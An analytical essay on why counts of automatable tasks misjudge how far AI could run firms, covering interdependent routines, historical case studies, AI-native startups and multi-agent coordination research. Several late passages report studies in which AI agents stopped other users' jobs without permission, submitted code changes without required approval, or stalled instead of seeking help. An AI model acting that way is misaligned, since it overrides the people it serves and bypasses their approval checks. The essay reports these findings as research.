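The same kind of work was also more likely to involve AI when neighboring tasks did. AI use in the task just before or after raised the likelihood by about 12 percentage points without controls for the type of occupation or activity, and by 4 to 6 points with them. With these controls, AI use two tasks away no longer made a clear difference.

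The third finding is that, among occupations with the same share of exposed tasks, people used AI for fewer tasks where the exposed ones were more scattered. History teachers, sales engineers and supervisors of firefighters each have 25 tasks, of which 32 percent are exposed, but they differ in how scattered the exposed tasks are and in how much they use AI. The result depends on which tasks the researchers count as suitable for AI when measuring how scattered they are. It was clear when they included tasks for which a language model needs additional software. When they left those out, only 14 percent of all tasks counted as suitable, and the estimates were too imprecise to show an effect.

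The language model used to order the tasks may put similar ones next to each other. If AI is good at one task, it is often good at similar ones, so runs could appear in the data even if nobody chained tasks together. Ten alternative prompts produced sequences that agreed on the order of about four in five pairs of tasks, and the main results held. This shows that the wording of the prompt mattered little, but not that people work in that order.

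The October 2026 revision provides better evidence. It adds business processes for which working groups of practitioners had listed the steps in the order they perform them. AI use was clustered in consecutive steps in these processes too. The language model's method also recovered much of the order of steps in these processes and in software logs of people's work. However, the practitioners' lists cover only operational processes, not the full range of occupations.

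These data do not show whether anyone checked the work between two neighboring tasks. A person may ask Claude to analyze data, read the analysis carefully, and only then ask for a report. The researchers do not claim to have shown that chaining causes the patterns they found. Their evidence better supports the simpler point that two jobs with the same exposure can differ in how much people use AI, partly because of how each job's tasks fit together.

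### Errors in both directions

Suppose a task count treats a step as suitable for AI if AI succeeds at it more than half the time. By that count, 67 percent of the three-step workflow is suitable, although the cheapest arrangement has AI do every step. The figure for the four-step workflow is 50 percent in either order, although AI does half the steps in one order and none in the other. The count can therefore be too low, correct or too high, so it would be a mistake to lower all task counts because tasks depend on each other.

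Whether a count of automatable tasks overstates or understates how much AI could do depends largely on how easily the firm can check results and try again. Where a person can quickly recognize a bad result and another attempt takes little time or money, the count may be too low, because AI can take over even steps it does worse than people. This is true of much programming and of preparing documents for someone who knows exactly what they should contain.

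Running a business often lacks both features. If an AI agent commits the wholesale firm to a year's deliveries from a new supplier, nobody can tell from the signed contract whether the supplier will still be reliable in the autumn, and by then it is too late to try again. For a long series of such decisions, multiplying the success rates gives a better estimate than averaging them, unless someone notices a mistake early enough to correct it.

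Ratings also seem to be least reliable for supervisory work. Lund and colleagues report that Yin and colleagues repeated the original exposure ratings with three newer language models, whose average scores differed by a factor of 3.6. The models disagreed most about supervisory roles and about jobs that combine thinking with physical work. This may be because the value of a supervisor's task depends heavily on what other people are doing, so the task description gives a rater little information.

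## Dependence between routines: changing an old organization or building a new one

Routines depend on each other much as tasks do. At the wholesale firm, reordering works only if the people who receive deliveries record them the same day. A firm that wants to improve one routine may therefore have to change several others, and that can cost more than the improvement is worth.

### Seven routines in a photo laboratory

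In *The Dynamics of Interrelated Routines*, Kremser and Schreyögg use the term "cluster" for a group of routines that each contribute part of a common result. They studied a cluster at CEWE, a German company that develops and prints photographs. In the late 1980s, 35mm film brought in more than 80 percent of CEWE's revenue. Its main plant processed this film in seven routines, which included sorting orders, splicing films together, developing them, printing the pictures, and cutting and packing the prints.

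The teams did not have to watch each other work because CEWE had defined what would start each routine, its main steps and the result other teams could expect. The film developers, for example, received a trolley with a roll of no more than 100 orders and a card listing the machine settings to use.

Many details of one routine existed to serve other routines. The splicers made their rolls a certain size because of the speed of the paper-developing machines, the plant's main bottleneck. Filling out the cards made splicing harder, but three later teams relied on the cards. Someone who set out to improve splicing alone might well have abolished them. CEWE had no written manuals that would have warned an outsider, or an AI agent, against this.

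### Why CEWE gave up on digital printing

Routines are complementary when each is worth more because of the others. A new routine that disrupts how they fit together causes what Kremser and Schreyögg call misfit costs, which affect the whole cluster of routines.

In 1991, CEWE began offering customers their pictures on a CD. The new workstation could process about 10 orders an hour, while a printing station handled about 500, so putting it in the main line would have slowed everything down. CEWE instead put it near the end, after the film had been cut and packed. Workers had to splice the strips back together, scan them, burn the CD, cut the film again and repack the order. This was a clumsy way to make CDs, but few customers wanted them, and the other routines hardly had to change.

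Digital cameras, which reached the amateur market in the mid-1990s, were a bigger problem. Printing from digital files made splicing and film development unnecessary. Digital orders could be any size, but the containers in the plant's transport system held only about 70 pictures each. The pictures also had different proportions, so workers had to cut and pack them by hand. Any plant manager responsible for speed, cost and quality had good reason to object, and in 1997 top management stopped trying to introduce digital printing at the main plant.

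CEWE then founded a separate company, CEWE Digital, which could design its routines without regard to the old ones. After some years of experimentation it became very successful, and CEWE is now a fully digital business.

Feldman's housing officials changed their routines all the time. Kremser and Schreyögg argue that clusters of routines work against such change, because people keep new routines that fit the existing ones and reject those that don't. The CEWE case supports this, but it is a single case, which they reconstructed largely from interviews some fifteen years after the decision. Changing technology may also partly explain CEWE Digital's success. Amateur digital cameras took poor pictures in the mid-1990s, and CEWE Digital was still operating when they improved.

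### Knowing the parts and knowing how they fit

CEWE's managers could see that digital printing would not fit, but established firms sometimes fail to notice that anything important has changed. *Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) explains this by distinguishing knowledge of a product's parts (component knowledge) from knowledge of how those parts work together (architectural knowledge). A maker of ceiling fans already knows about the motors and blades in a portable fan, but these parts interact differently in a smaller fan.

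Once an industry has settled on a design, firms mostly improve its parts. Their knowledge of how the parts fit together remains in habits, such as which engineers meet every week and what information they ignore. This knowledge is hard to correct because nobody thinks about it anymore.

Henderson and Clark tested this idea on the makers of photolithographic aligners, the machines that position and project circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. They collected data on every development project from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed more than a hundred people. Four times, a new generation of machines combined largely the same technologies in a new way, and each time a new entrant took the lead. Perkin-Elmer had 78 percent of sales in one generation and 10 percent in the next, when GCA led with 55 percent. GCA then fell to 12 percent in the following generation.

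Kasper Instruments supplied about half the market for machines in which the mask, a plate carrying the pattern, touched the wafer. In 1973 it introduced a machine that could also hold the mask slightly above the wafer, which reduced damage. The width of the gap now had to be very precise, but Kasper only slightly modified the old mechanism for setting it. When customers complained, Kasper blamed errors in their processing, which had been the usual cause of trouble with its older machines. When Canon brought out a better machine, a team at Kasper examined it and called it a copy of their own, overlooking the redesigned gap mechanism. Kasper left the industry in 1981, though it also had manufacturing problems and several changes of management.

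Perkin-Elmer's mistake is the closest parallel to counting automatable tasks. Its engineers correctly forecast how each component of a rival technology would improve, but they underestimated the technology as a whole because they did not foresee that better lenses and better light-sensitive coatings would together give it a decisive advantage.

Henderson and Clark studied product design and only suggest that the same may be true of how a firm's departments work together. CEWE's plant provides some evidence for this.

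### What factories did with electricity

The best-known historical argument for a long delay comes from the economic historian Paul David, who studied how American factories adopted electricity. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) summarizes and extends his argument. In factories that ran on steam or water, shafts and belts carried power to the machines. Many owners at first kept this system and added electric motors, each of which turned a shaft for a group of machines.

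In the 1920s, firms built many new plants in which each machine had its own motor. They could arrange the machines on one floor in the order of production, and stop one section without stopping the rest. For about three decades, manufacturing output had grown less than 1 percent a year faster than the capital and labor used to produce it. Between 1919 and 1929, it grew more than 5 percent a year faster.

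Cheaper energy alone could not have had such an effect, since Devine estimated in *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) that energy made up only 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs. David and Wright attribute only part of the surge to redesign. They also point to the sharp rise in wages after mass immigration from Europe ended, which changed how firms hired and kept workers, and to good conditions for investment in the 1920s. They think earlier owners were reasonable to wait, because replacing an old plant that still worked was not profitable.

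Other economists dispute how long the delay was and what caused it. Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), in *Powering Up Productivity*, compared energy-intensive industries with less energy-intensive ones, in counties near early hydroelectric plants and farther away. Near the plants, the energy-intensive industries were already gaining in productivity by 1900, and within ten years they had changed their equipment and mix of occupations. The researchers find a long delay only when they leave out location. By their account, factories could reorganize fairly quickly once they had cheap power, but most had to wait for it.

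*Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) followed 714 cotton mills in North Carolina. Between 1905 and 1926, the share using electricity rose from 5 to 83 percent, and mills that electrified became more productive than those that did not. Water-powered mills were slower to switch than steam-powered ones, which Damron takes as a sign that their owners had too much invested in the old system. Mills owned by partnerships or individuals were slower than those owned by corporations, probably because they found it harder to raise money. Being near a hydroelectric plant helped only within about 30 kilometers.

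The dispute matters for AI because a firm can use a model over the internet without waiting for anyone to build a power line. If factories were slow to electrify mainly because they lacked cheap power, AI could transform firms much faster than electricity did. If old plants were the main obstacle, a firm's existing routines could delay AI in the same way.

### Slow adoption and missing competence

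These cases suggest that AI's effect on existing organizations will lag behind counts of automatable tasks. A count can rise the day a company releases a new model, but a firm that wants to use the model for more than isolated tasks has to change the routines around it. When AI improves quickly, the gap between the count and the effect should widen.

Such a gap does not show that AI lacks organizational competence, although people often conflate the two. A mill owner's decision to keep his water wheel was evidence about his finances, but it showed very little about electric motors. If the wholesale firm doesn't let an AI agent place orders because its accounting system requires an employee's signature, the problem is slow adoption. If the firm does let the agent place orders, and the agent buys goods for a warehouse that is already full, the problem is the agent's lack of competence. The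 two cases might look the same in records of AI use, because in neither would the firm be using AI for purchasing a year later.

Slow adoption and missing competence call for different forecasts. Competition can overcome slow adoption even if AI stops improving, since firms that reorganize can take customers from those that don't. Missing competence lasts until AI improves or people find a way to make up for it. It would also hold back a new firm, possibly more than an old one, because a new firm has no experienced staff to catch the agent's mistakes. New firms are therefore a better test of what AI can do than old ones.

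Each problem affects the other. Managers have good reason to hesitate if agents keep buying goods for full warehouses. And an AI that understood how a firm's routines fit together could help redesign them, which would shorten the delay.

### When a firm should ignore a better forecast

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2020), in *The Adoption of Artificial Intelligence at the System Level*, a preliminary draft, show with a simple model that a firm can be right not to use an AI that does its task well. In the model, one person makes a decision that depends on outside conditions, such as what customers will want. Colleagues plan their own work around the usual decision and cannot find out in time if it changes. AI sometimes reveals that another decision would be better. The firm should ignore this information if

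α ≤ q × (K − 1) × γ

Here α is the gain from making the right decision, K is the number of people making decisions, γ is the firm's gain when one colleague's plans fit the decision, and q is the chance that a colleague knows how to make them fit.

Suppose the wholesale firm's buyer learns from AI that a different order would earn an extra $1,000. Four colleagues have planned around the usual order. Each has a 90 percent chance of knowing how to fit in with it, and each who does saves the firm $400. Changing the order would therefore cost an average of 0.9 × 4 × $400, or $1,440, so the buyer should place the usual one. If the firm reorganized so that only $200 depended on each colleague's plans, the cost would fall to $720 and the buyer should change the order.

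The condition does not depend on how often the AI finds a better order. An AI that found one nine times out of ten would score far higher on the task than one that did so once in ten, but it would be just as useless to the unreorganized firm. This result assumes that colleagues don't hear about the change. If the buyer or an AI agent could tell everyone easily and clearly, much of the loss would disappear.

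Agrawal and his co-authors were responding to the economist Timothy Bresnahan, who argued that firms adopt AI where a decision is self-contained and mistakes do little harm. Amazon's product recommendations are an example, since a bad one changes only what a shopper sees. Agrawal and his co-authors agree that this is often true, but find that firms whose decisions are closely connected and who have more at stake can gain the most when there are several risky alternatives and better predictions help everyone choose the same one. With good enough predictions, for instance, Amazon could ship goods before customers order them. It would then have to coordinate its recommendations with its shipping and collect whatever people didn't want. Rating the recommendation task alone would not reveal that possibility.

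### Tasks that disappear

The fixed-design premise is that an organization run by AI would have the same tasks as today's. CEWE's digital business did not need to splice or develop film, so nobody had to automate these tasks for it. Electrified factories eliminated some of the work of carrying materials between machines. The saving was substantial because handling materials accounted for more than 20 percent of the average factory's wage bill, according to a 1934 estimate that Damron cites.

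Some office tasks exist largely because the workers are human. Employees hold status meetings because they cannot see what their colleagues have done. They write handover notes when they go on vacation, and they train replacements when people leave. A firm built around AI agents with shared records might need much less of this, and an agent that did several consecutive steps would not need handovers between them.

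Suppose a firm's staff work 1,000 hours a week and AI could do 700 of them, so a task count gives 70 percent. The other 300 hours include 150 of meetings, handovers and training. In a new firm that did not need those 150 hours, AI could do 700 of 850, or 82 percent, so the original count would have been too low. But if people in the new firm had to spend 200 hours checking the AI agents' work, AI's share would be 700 of 1,050, or 67 percent.

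The percentage can also mislead if the tasks that disappear are ones AI could already do, such as writing up minutes. If 150 hours of these tasks disappeared, AI's share would fall to 550 of 850 hours, or 65 percent, although people would still have the same 300 hours of work. The number of hours that still require people is a better guide than the percentage to how close AI is to running the firm.

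People can also easily overestimate how much would disappear. A driver may use a status meeting to mention that a customer seems unhappy, and a firm that abolished the meeting would need another way to find out.

### Firms built around AI

Kim and Koning (2026), in *AI-Native Firms*, studied American startups that received their first financing between 2020 and 2024, along with companies from the startup program Y Combinator. The sample included nearly 2,900 Y Combinator startups and tens of thousands of other companies, according to HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?*. Startups built around AI had 25 percent fewer employees than other startups of the same age and industry, and investors valued them about as highly. The shares of managers and entry-level workers on their staff were each roughly 15 percent lower, and the share of engineers was 13 percent higher.

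If an ordinary startup had 40 employees, including 8 managers, its AI-native counterpart would have about 30 employees, including about 5 managers. That is a noticeable change in design, but people still run the company.

Kim and Koning attribute the difference partly to AI changing how employees work and partly to firms building AI into what they sell. They find that the second is a primary way these startups grow without large teams. Meyer, in *The Org Chart Lean Spent Decades Flattening, AI Just Skipped*, describes one of their examples, a company called FazeShift. Its AI agents handle exceptions and resolve cases that ordinary software cannot, so the company never built a department for this work and did not have to automate one task by task or persuade its staff to change.

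Researchers at the University of North Carolina also found that generative AI lets startups raise money and reach milestones with fewer workers (UNC Kenan-Flagler, *Generative AI is changing how startups scale*). However, Walker (2026) observes in *Startups Grow Faster With Fewer Employees Than Ever* that AI-native startups spend as much as before or more, because payments for using AI models replace wages.

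These findings are better evidence about the design of firms than about AI's competence. Valuations reflect what investors expect, and investors may have been too enthusiastic about anything involving AI. The founders who chose to build around AI may also differ from those who did not. But all these startups date from 2024 or earlier, so founders starting now with more capable agents might need even fewer people.

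### What a new firm still has to build

A new firm still has to develop routines. Henderson and Clark point out that new entrants also have to learn how the parts of a new design fit together, though they have the advantage of being able to organize around it from the start. CEWE Digital needed some years of experimentation even though its wealthy parent company knew the photo business. An AI-native wholesaler would have to discover for itself how early to warn customers about a late delivery, or which orders need a second check.

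The advantage of starting fresh may not last, either. GCA overtook Perkin-Elmer with a new design and then lost its lead to Nikon, partly because GCA had organized its engineers around that design. A firm that puts human checks wherever today's AI agents often fail may find in two years that the checks are in the wrong places. Redesigning the firm would probably be easier if most of its routines were software and instructions to agents, but its employees and customers would still have to adjust.

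A new firm also cannot redesign the organizations it deals with. The wholesaler's suppliers may insist on settling disputes by phone, and its customers may want a person they can hold to a promise. Rules that require a human professional apply to new firms too. An AI-native firm also depends on the company that supplies its models, which can raise prices or withdraw a model the firm's routines rely on. A firm built around AI may have to wait for its suppliers and customers to change before it can drop some of the tasks on the old list, just as cotton mills far from a hydroelectric plant had to wait for the grid.

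## Coordination, authority and conflicting interests

A firm that starts from scratch can leave old routines behind, but it still has to coordinate its members' work and settle their disagreements. *When Coordination Is Avoidable* (Ju, 2026) quotes Thomas Malone and Kevin Crowston's 1994 definition of coordination as "managing dependencies among activities".

### Plans, rules, managers and meetings

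Malone and Crowston sorted dependencies into types and listed ways to manage each. If two departments of the wholesale firm need the same delivery van, the firm can serve whoever asks first, set priorities, give each department a fixed share of the van's time or let a manager decide. If the warehouse packs goods for the driver, the goods have to be ready on time and in a form the driver can use. The firm might ensure this with a schedule and a standard label.

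The way tasks depend on each other determines which coordination method works with the least effort. Thompson thought that uniform rules were enough for pooled work, while sequential work needed plans and schedules. Reciprocal work needed mutual adjustment, in which people keep responding to what the others do, and this takes the most effort.

In 1976 Andrew Van de Ven, André Delbecq and Richard Koenig published a study of 197 work units in a large employment agency. Units with more uncertain tasks relied less on rules and supervisors and more on meetings and direct contact between colleagues. Units whose members depended more on each other coordinated more, above all through meetings, and larger units relied more on rules. A task list may include attending meetings, but it doesn't show how many meetings the work requires. That number could change considerably if AI made the work more predictable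 or divided it differently.

### Teams of agents with one goal

Developers often divide a job among several AI agents and give them company-style titles, such as planner and reviewer. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues studied how such teams go wrong in seven popular software frameworks for setting up groups of agents. They identified 14 kinds of failure by closely reading 150 records of runs, then used those categories to label more than 1,600 records. Some failures came from how people had specified the job and the roles, others from misunderstandings between agents or poor checking of the result. The agents ran on models from around 2024, so the frequency of each failure is now mostly of historical interest.

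A larger experiment compared teams with single agents directly. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran nine models on six sets of tasks, either alone or in one of four kinds of team. In the simplest team, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers together. In the others they debated as equals, reported to a coordinating agent, or did some of both. Teams and single agents had about the same total computing budget. The average success rates for single agents and for teams with a coordinating agent were:

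| Tasks | One agent | Team with a coordinating agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 62% |
| Web research | 32% | 32% |
| Software repair | 52% | 51% |
| Command-line work | 34% | 28% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 28% |

The financial questions were easy to divide. One agent could follow regulatory news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations, and the coordinating agent then combined their findings. The Minecraft tasks were harder to divide. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the wall. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third to craft the wall. Their messages to each other used up much of the budget. Across all the tasks, a single agent averaged about 7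 turns of reasoning, and a team with a coordinating agent averaged about 28.

Kim and colleagues also report that agents working separately amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinating agent. These figures estimate how much extra computing work the coordination failures caused. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents.

The researchers suggest, as a rule of thumb, that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds at about 45 percent of the tasks. If the rule holds, better models will make teams less useful for any given kind of work. The rule correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of 16 further comparisons, though each used only 20 tasks. The statistical relationship behind the threshold is also no longer significant once the researchers account for having only six sets of tasks.

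In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) tested the rule in customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. They ran about 7,950 conversations with simulated customers, using six models, most of them small. In each team, one agent planned and talked to the customer, another used the database, and a third advised on company policy. On average, teams scored 28 points lower than single agents. In the two cases where the single agent was weak enough for the rule to predict a gain from using a team, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower.

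However, the researchers report a flaw in the team's design. The planning agent never saw the descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent made only about a quarter of the record changes exactly as the planning agent had ordered. A human manager who had never seen the firm's order form would have similar trouble. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the harm a bad handover can do than of what teams of agents can do.

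*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports 25,960 runs in which 19 current models worked with AI partners and were scored on eight dimensions of teamwork. On the third-hardest dimension, GPT-6 Astra scored 87 and gpt-oss-120b, a much weaker open model, scored 0. On the hardest, both scored 16, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 9. Most dimensions of teamwork seem to improve as models get stronger, but at least one has hardly improved, and a forecaster who extended the trend in task scores would miss this.

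### Where coordination is unnecessary

Some work needs no coordination. Ju applies a result from distributed computing, the study of programs that run on many machines at once. Such a program can give correct results without coordination if and only if its job is monotonic, meaning that new information can add to earlier conclusions but never overturn them.

If five clerks each list the late deliveries in a different region, one clerk's findings don't affect the other lists, and anyone can combine them. But if five departments each decide how to spend part of a shared $100,000, somebody has to compare their plans, because one department can spend $30,000 only if the others spend no more than $70,000 in total.

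Ju proves that pooled work is monotonic under certain assumptions. Sequential work is also monotonic if results arrive in the right order and each worker only builds on what came before. Reciprocal work may or may not be monotonic. A reviewer might add a missing example to a report, which leaves its earlier conclusions standing, but might also make the writer withdraw a conclusion, and then anyone who has already acted on it may have to start again.

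To estimate how much coordination a firm could avoid, let f be the share of tasks that need it, and let c be how many times as much a task costs with coordination as without. If the firm coordinates everything, the avoidable share of its spending is

avoidable share = (1 − f) × (c − 1)/c

For example, if 100 tasks cost $1 each without coordination and $3 each with it, and 26 of them need it, a firm that coordinates all 100 spends $300. Coordinating only the 26 would bring the total to $152, with $78 for those tasks and $74 for the rest, so the firm could have avoided 49 percent of its spending.

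Ju classified 65 workflows from a standard list of business processes and found that 48, or 74 percent, were monotonic. The other 17 all involved sharing a limited resource, such as a budget, staff or stock. Ju then used a language model to classify 13,417 O\*NET tasks as if each were divided among several agents, and it labeled 42 percent monotonic. Management had the lowest share of any occupational group, at 32 percent. In Ju's simulations, coordination multiplied the computing cost by 2.3 to 4.4, which makes 42 to 57 percent of spending avoidable for the business workflows and 24 to 32 percent for the O\*NET tasks. These savings are upper limits because real firms don't coordinate everything equally, and many already leave work like the clerks' regional lists uncoordinated.

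The simulations covered ten tasks and three models from 2025, with ten runs of each. When agents worked without seeing each other's output, they failed every run of the four tasks that involved a shared resource, such as dividing a budget. They nearly always succeeded on the other six, except that two of the models often mishandled passing on a customer's complaint. Coordination largely solved the problem, and the failures follow almost directly from the set-up, since agents who cannot see each other's spending plans will stay within a shared budget only by luck.

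Whether a task needs coordination also depends on how the firm sets it up. When Ju reclassified ten of the workflows under different but reasonable assumptions, three changed category. If a manager gave each department $20,000 in advance, their spending decisions would be independent, though one department might run short while another had money left over. Such a shortfall wouldn't change the classification, because Ju tests whether the result is valid, not how good it is.

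### Agents competing for the same resource

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested agents in the situation where Ju expects coordination to matter most. Each user had a separate agent, and the users had to share a scarce resource. The models could easily handle each request on its own, so a count of automatable tasks would have included it.

In one environment, 4 to 16 researchers had jobs to run overnight, but their shared computing budget could not cover every job. A single Claude Opus 5 agent serving all the researchers achieved 64 percent of the best possible value. A team of agents that could message each other achieved 30 percent, and a team that could not message achieved 7 percent.

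Larger teams often did very little. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66 percent of agents in teams of four took any action, compared with 10 percent in teams of sixteen. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT and Alibaba's Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Opus 5 never did this. Runs with such interference usually achieved more in total than other runs of the same scenario, so the agents were partly acting as managers without having been given that role.

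Paliskara and colleagues then added a lead agent with no jobs of its own and told it to rank everyone's jobs by value. With this lead, teams serving four or eight users did better than the single agent. In another environment, four programmers' agents competed to get their changes into a software release. Opus 5 agents that had a list of priorities but no lead did about as well there as a team with a lead. So a rule can replace a manager for agents, as it can for people, at least when someone knows which rule to write.

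More communication did not always help. In a simulated clinic, agents had to find same-day appointments for urgent patients by moving routine ones. Opus 5 agents that shared only a calendar and patient notes succeeded 81 percent of the time, compared with 69.5 percent when they could also message each other. When they failed, the agents often had all the facts but still booked the urgent patient for a later day rather than move a routine one. Clearer instructions, including a rule against postponing urgent patients, raised the team's success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 percent.

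These failures were therefore fairly easy to fix, and a forecaster should not treat them as permanent limits on AI. But the researchers could work out which instruction was missing because they knew the best outcome for each scenario and could read what the agents had done, whereas the head of a real clinic would first have to notice the problem.

Companies also divide authority on purpose. *SWE-Team-Bench* (Wang, Yuan and Jiang, 2026) turned 246 real software problems into 250 exercises for teams of four or five agents, each acting for a different person. Only the programmer's agent could change the code. A reviewer and the code's owner had to approve the change, and only the agent in charge of testing could submit it. Each agent had files that the others could not read.

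The best team of current models fixed 35.2 percent of the problems. In 63 to 81 percent of the runs where a current model's team completed every required step, the change still failed the official tests. Some of these failures may have had nothing to do with teamwork, because the agents saw a cut-down copy of each program, typically four files with 116 lines in all, while the tests ran on the whole program.

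When an agent that had to approve a change could not read the records it needed, Claude Opus 5.5 teams waited until they ran out of turns, whereas GPT-6.1 Sol teams usually submitted the change without the approval. An experienced employee would probably have instead asked somebody who could read the records. At the wholesale firm, the teams risked a missed delivery by waiting or an unauthorized payment by going ahead.

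### One system in place of a team

In the computing-budget environment and the clinic, a single agent serving everyone usually did better than a team that had no extra help. AI may therefore reduce the need for coordination without becoming very good at it. People divide large jobs because no one person has the time or knowledge to do them alone. Kim and colleagues point out that a single agent keeps the whole history of its work in one place, while team members have to condense what they know into messages. If one AI system can do a job that used to take ten people, most of those messages are no longer needed.

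Two large software projects from 2026 support this idea. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The old version had about 535,000 lines, and the move took 11 days with one engineer supervising Claude. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, by Engineer's Codex, reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer led most of the work, with support from a team. He estimated that the AI cost about $120,000 and that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

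This would have been hard to predict by counting the tasks in a programmer's job. AI could already translate a piece of code. The change was in how many people had to agree with each other during the translation.

Both projects were unusually favorable cases, however. A working program already existed, so engineers could run the old and new versions on the same input and compare the results. They could find many mistakes within minutes and quickly try again. The old program also showed what the new one should do. Its makers had argued about features and divided the code into parts years before, and the AI could work from those decisions. A team writing a new product would still have to settle such disagreements, as would a wholesale firm deciding whether to drop its least profitable customers.

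The Bun port averaged nearly 49,000 lines a day. Nobody can read that much code carefully, so its supervisors must have relied largely on tests and samples, which is reasonable when the tests are good.

Firms also have reasons not to give a whole job to one system. A firm usually has one employee order goods and another approve the payment, so that a dishonest or careless employee cannot do much damage alone. Giving both steps to one agent would avoid a handover but remove the check. Using two agents might not restore it. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (Liu, 2026) warns that groups of agents can reproduce the same errors and then appear to agree, unless they draw on different models, tools or evidence.

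Using many agents isn't always a mistake either. Paliskara and colleagues mention that OpenAI used a large number of agents working together for its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematics may suit large groups because it is close to monotonic in Ju's sense. Once an agent has proved a step, no later discovery can make it false, although the step may turn out to be useless.

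### Routines as truces

Coordination problems can arise even when everyone wants the same thing, and in most organizations people want different things. Employees and managers disagree about how hard people should work and who gets to decide, and departments compete for money.

In the truces that Nelson and Winter describe, managers and employees have learned roughly what the other side will tolerate. Managers overlook small lapses, and employees do what is customary without bargaining over it every day. Because people may see any change as an attempt to gain an advantage, a firm will often keep a routine that it could in theory improve.

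At the wholesale firm, for instance, the sales staff may promise customers two rush deliveries a day, which the drivers make without complaint. An AI agent planning the routes correctly notices that the van has room for a third and adds it. The agent has done the listed task, "plan delivery routes", well, but the third delivery reopens a long dispute over unpaid overtime that the limit of two had settled.

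Agents that all had the same goal would have little need for a truce between competing interests. Liu argues that groups of agents resemble human organizations in how they divide and combine work, but that prompts, memory and permissions hold them together rather than motivation, identity or trust. An agent doesn't defend its status or form a coalition against another part of the organization. An organization made up entirely of such agents could therefore change its routines much more freely than a human firm, so a task count based on today's firms would understate how quickly it could adapt.

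Much depends on whether the agents share a goal. A firm that told its sales agent to increase revenue and its stock agent to keep inventory low would recreate a familiar conflict between departments. It could avoid this by telling both to raise profit, but it would then have to judge how much each had contributed, which is hard in human firms too. The agents could also share a goal that differs from the owner's. Paliskara and colleagues cite Shen and colleagues (2026), who found that teams of agents staffing simulated consulting and software firms were more effective but less aligned than individual agents.

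Other conflicts would remain even if the agents cooperated well. Human staff would still care about pay and workload, and might hold back information from a manager they distrusted. Customers would want lower prices and refunds, and some would try to trick the agent that grants them. Rivals could study a firm's agents and exploit any predictable behavior. Cooperation can also cause trouble, because agents within one firm may need to agree on prices, but the same agreement between agents of competing firms is usually illegal.

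An AI with a perfect score on negotiation tasks would still lack information about how much the people involved trust the firm. That trust depends partly on the firm's past behavior and on who will be held responsible for a broken promise.

### Who decides in practice

Being able to make a decision well is different from having the right to make it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A person with formal authority who knows too little to judge a proposal will often approve it, which gives real authority to whoever made the proposal.

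In their model, an owner and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is worth doing. If the owner finds out, she chooses the project she likes best. If only the subordinate does, she accepts his proposal, because picking a project blindly would be worse. Leaving aside the cost of finding out, her expected benefit, as a share of the best possible, is

benefit = E + (1 − E) × e × α

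Here E is the chance that the owner finds out, e is the chance that the subordinate does, and α is the chance that the subordinate's favorite project is also good for the owner.

Suppose the wholesale firm's owner has time to look properly into 10 percent of decisions. An AI agent finds a workable option 90 percent of the time, and the option it prefers suits her 80 percent of the time. Her benefit is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 75 percent of the maximum. The agent's choice prevails in 81 percent of cases, although she could overrule it in any of them. If she gave up the right to overrule it, her benefit would be 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 73 percent. Her formal authority adds less than two percentage points because she seldom knows enough to use it. The engineer supervising the Bun port may have been in a similar position, though he had tests to rely on.

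AI might therefore come to run much of an organization without anyone deciding that it should. A firm's organization chart and approval rules could stay the same while its human managers approved more and more AI proposals that they had no time to examine.

Aghion and Tirole also found that a subordinate who expects the owner to overrule him puts less effort into finding good projects. Close supervision probably wouldn't discourage an AI agent, so an owner could check its work as often as her time allowed. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (Wang, 2026) gives the example of a software team that can draft 4 changes a day, review 5 and integrate 9. If AI doubles the drafting, the team finishes only 5 changes a day, because it can't review more than that. If the team also increases its reviewing capacity to 8, it finishes 8. The gain from better AI thus depends on whether the firm lets something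 other than a person's attention determine which work passes review.

### Who signs and who answers

The law limits how far a firm can go in that direction. Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, requires every director of a corporation to be a natural person, so an organization with no people in it could not be an ordinary Delaware corporation. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company to certify its financial reports, and they can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. An AI could not provide that certification, even if it wrote a flawless report.

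The law allows software to do much more in everyday business. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every American state has adopted, two parties' software agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. The wholesale firm's agent could therefore order a year's supply of goods, and the firm would generally have to pay for it.

The company is also responsible for what its software tells people. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate Jake Moffatt because its chatbot had wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

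Liu notes that lawyers remain accountable for their advice when agents review the contracts, just as engineers are for the software they release. Some task counts, such as Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's, already allow for such barriers to automation.

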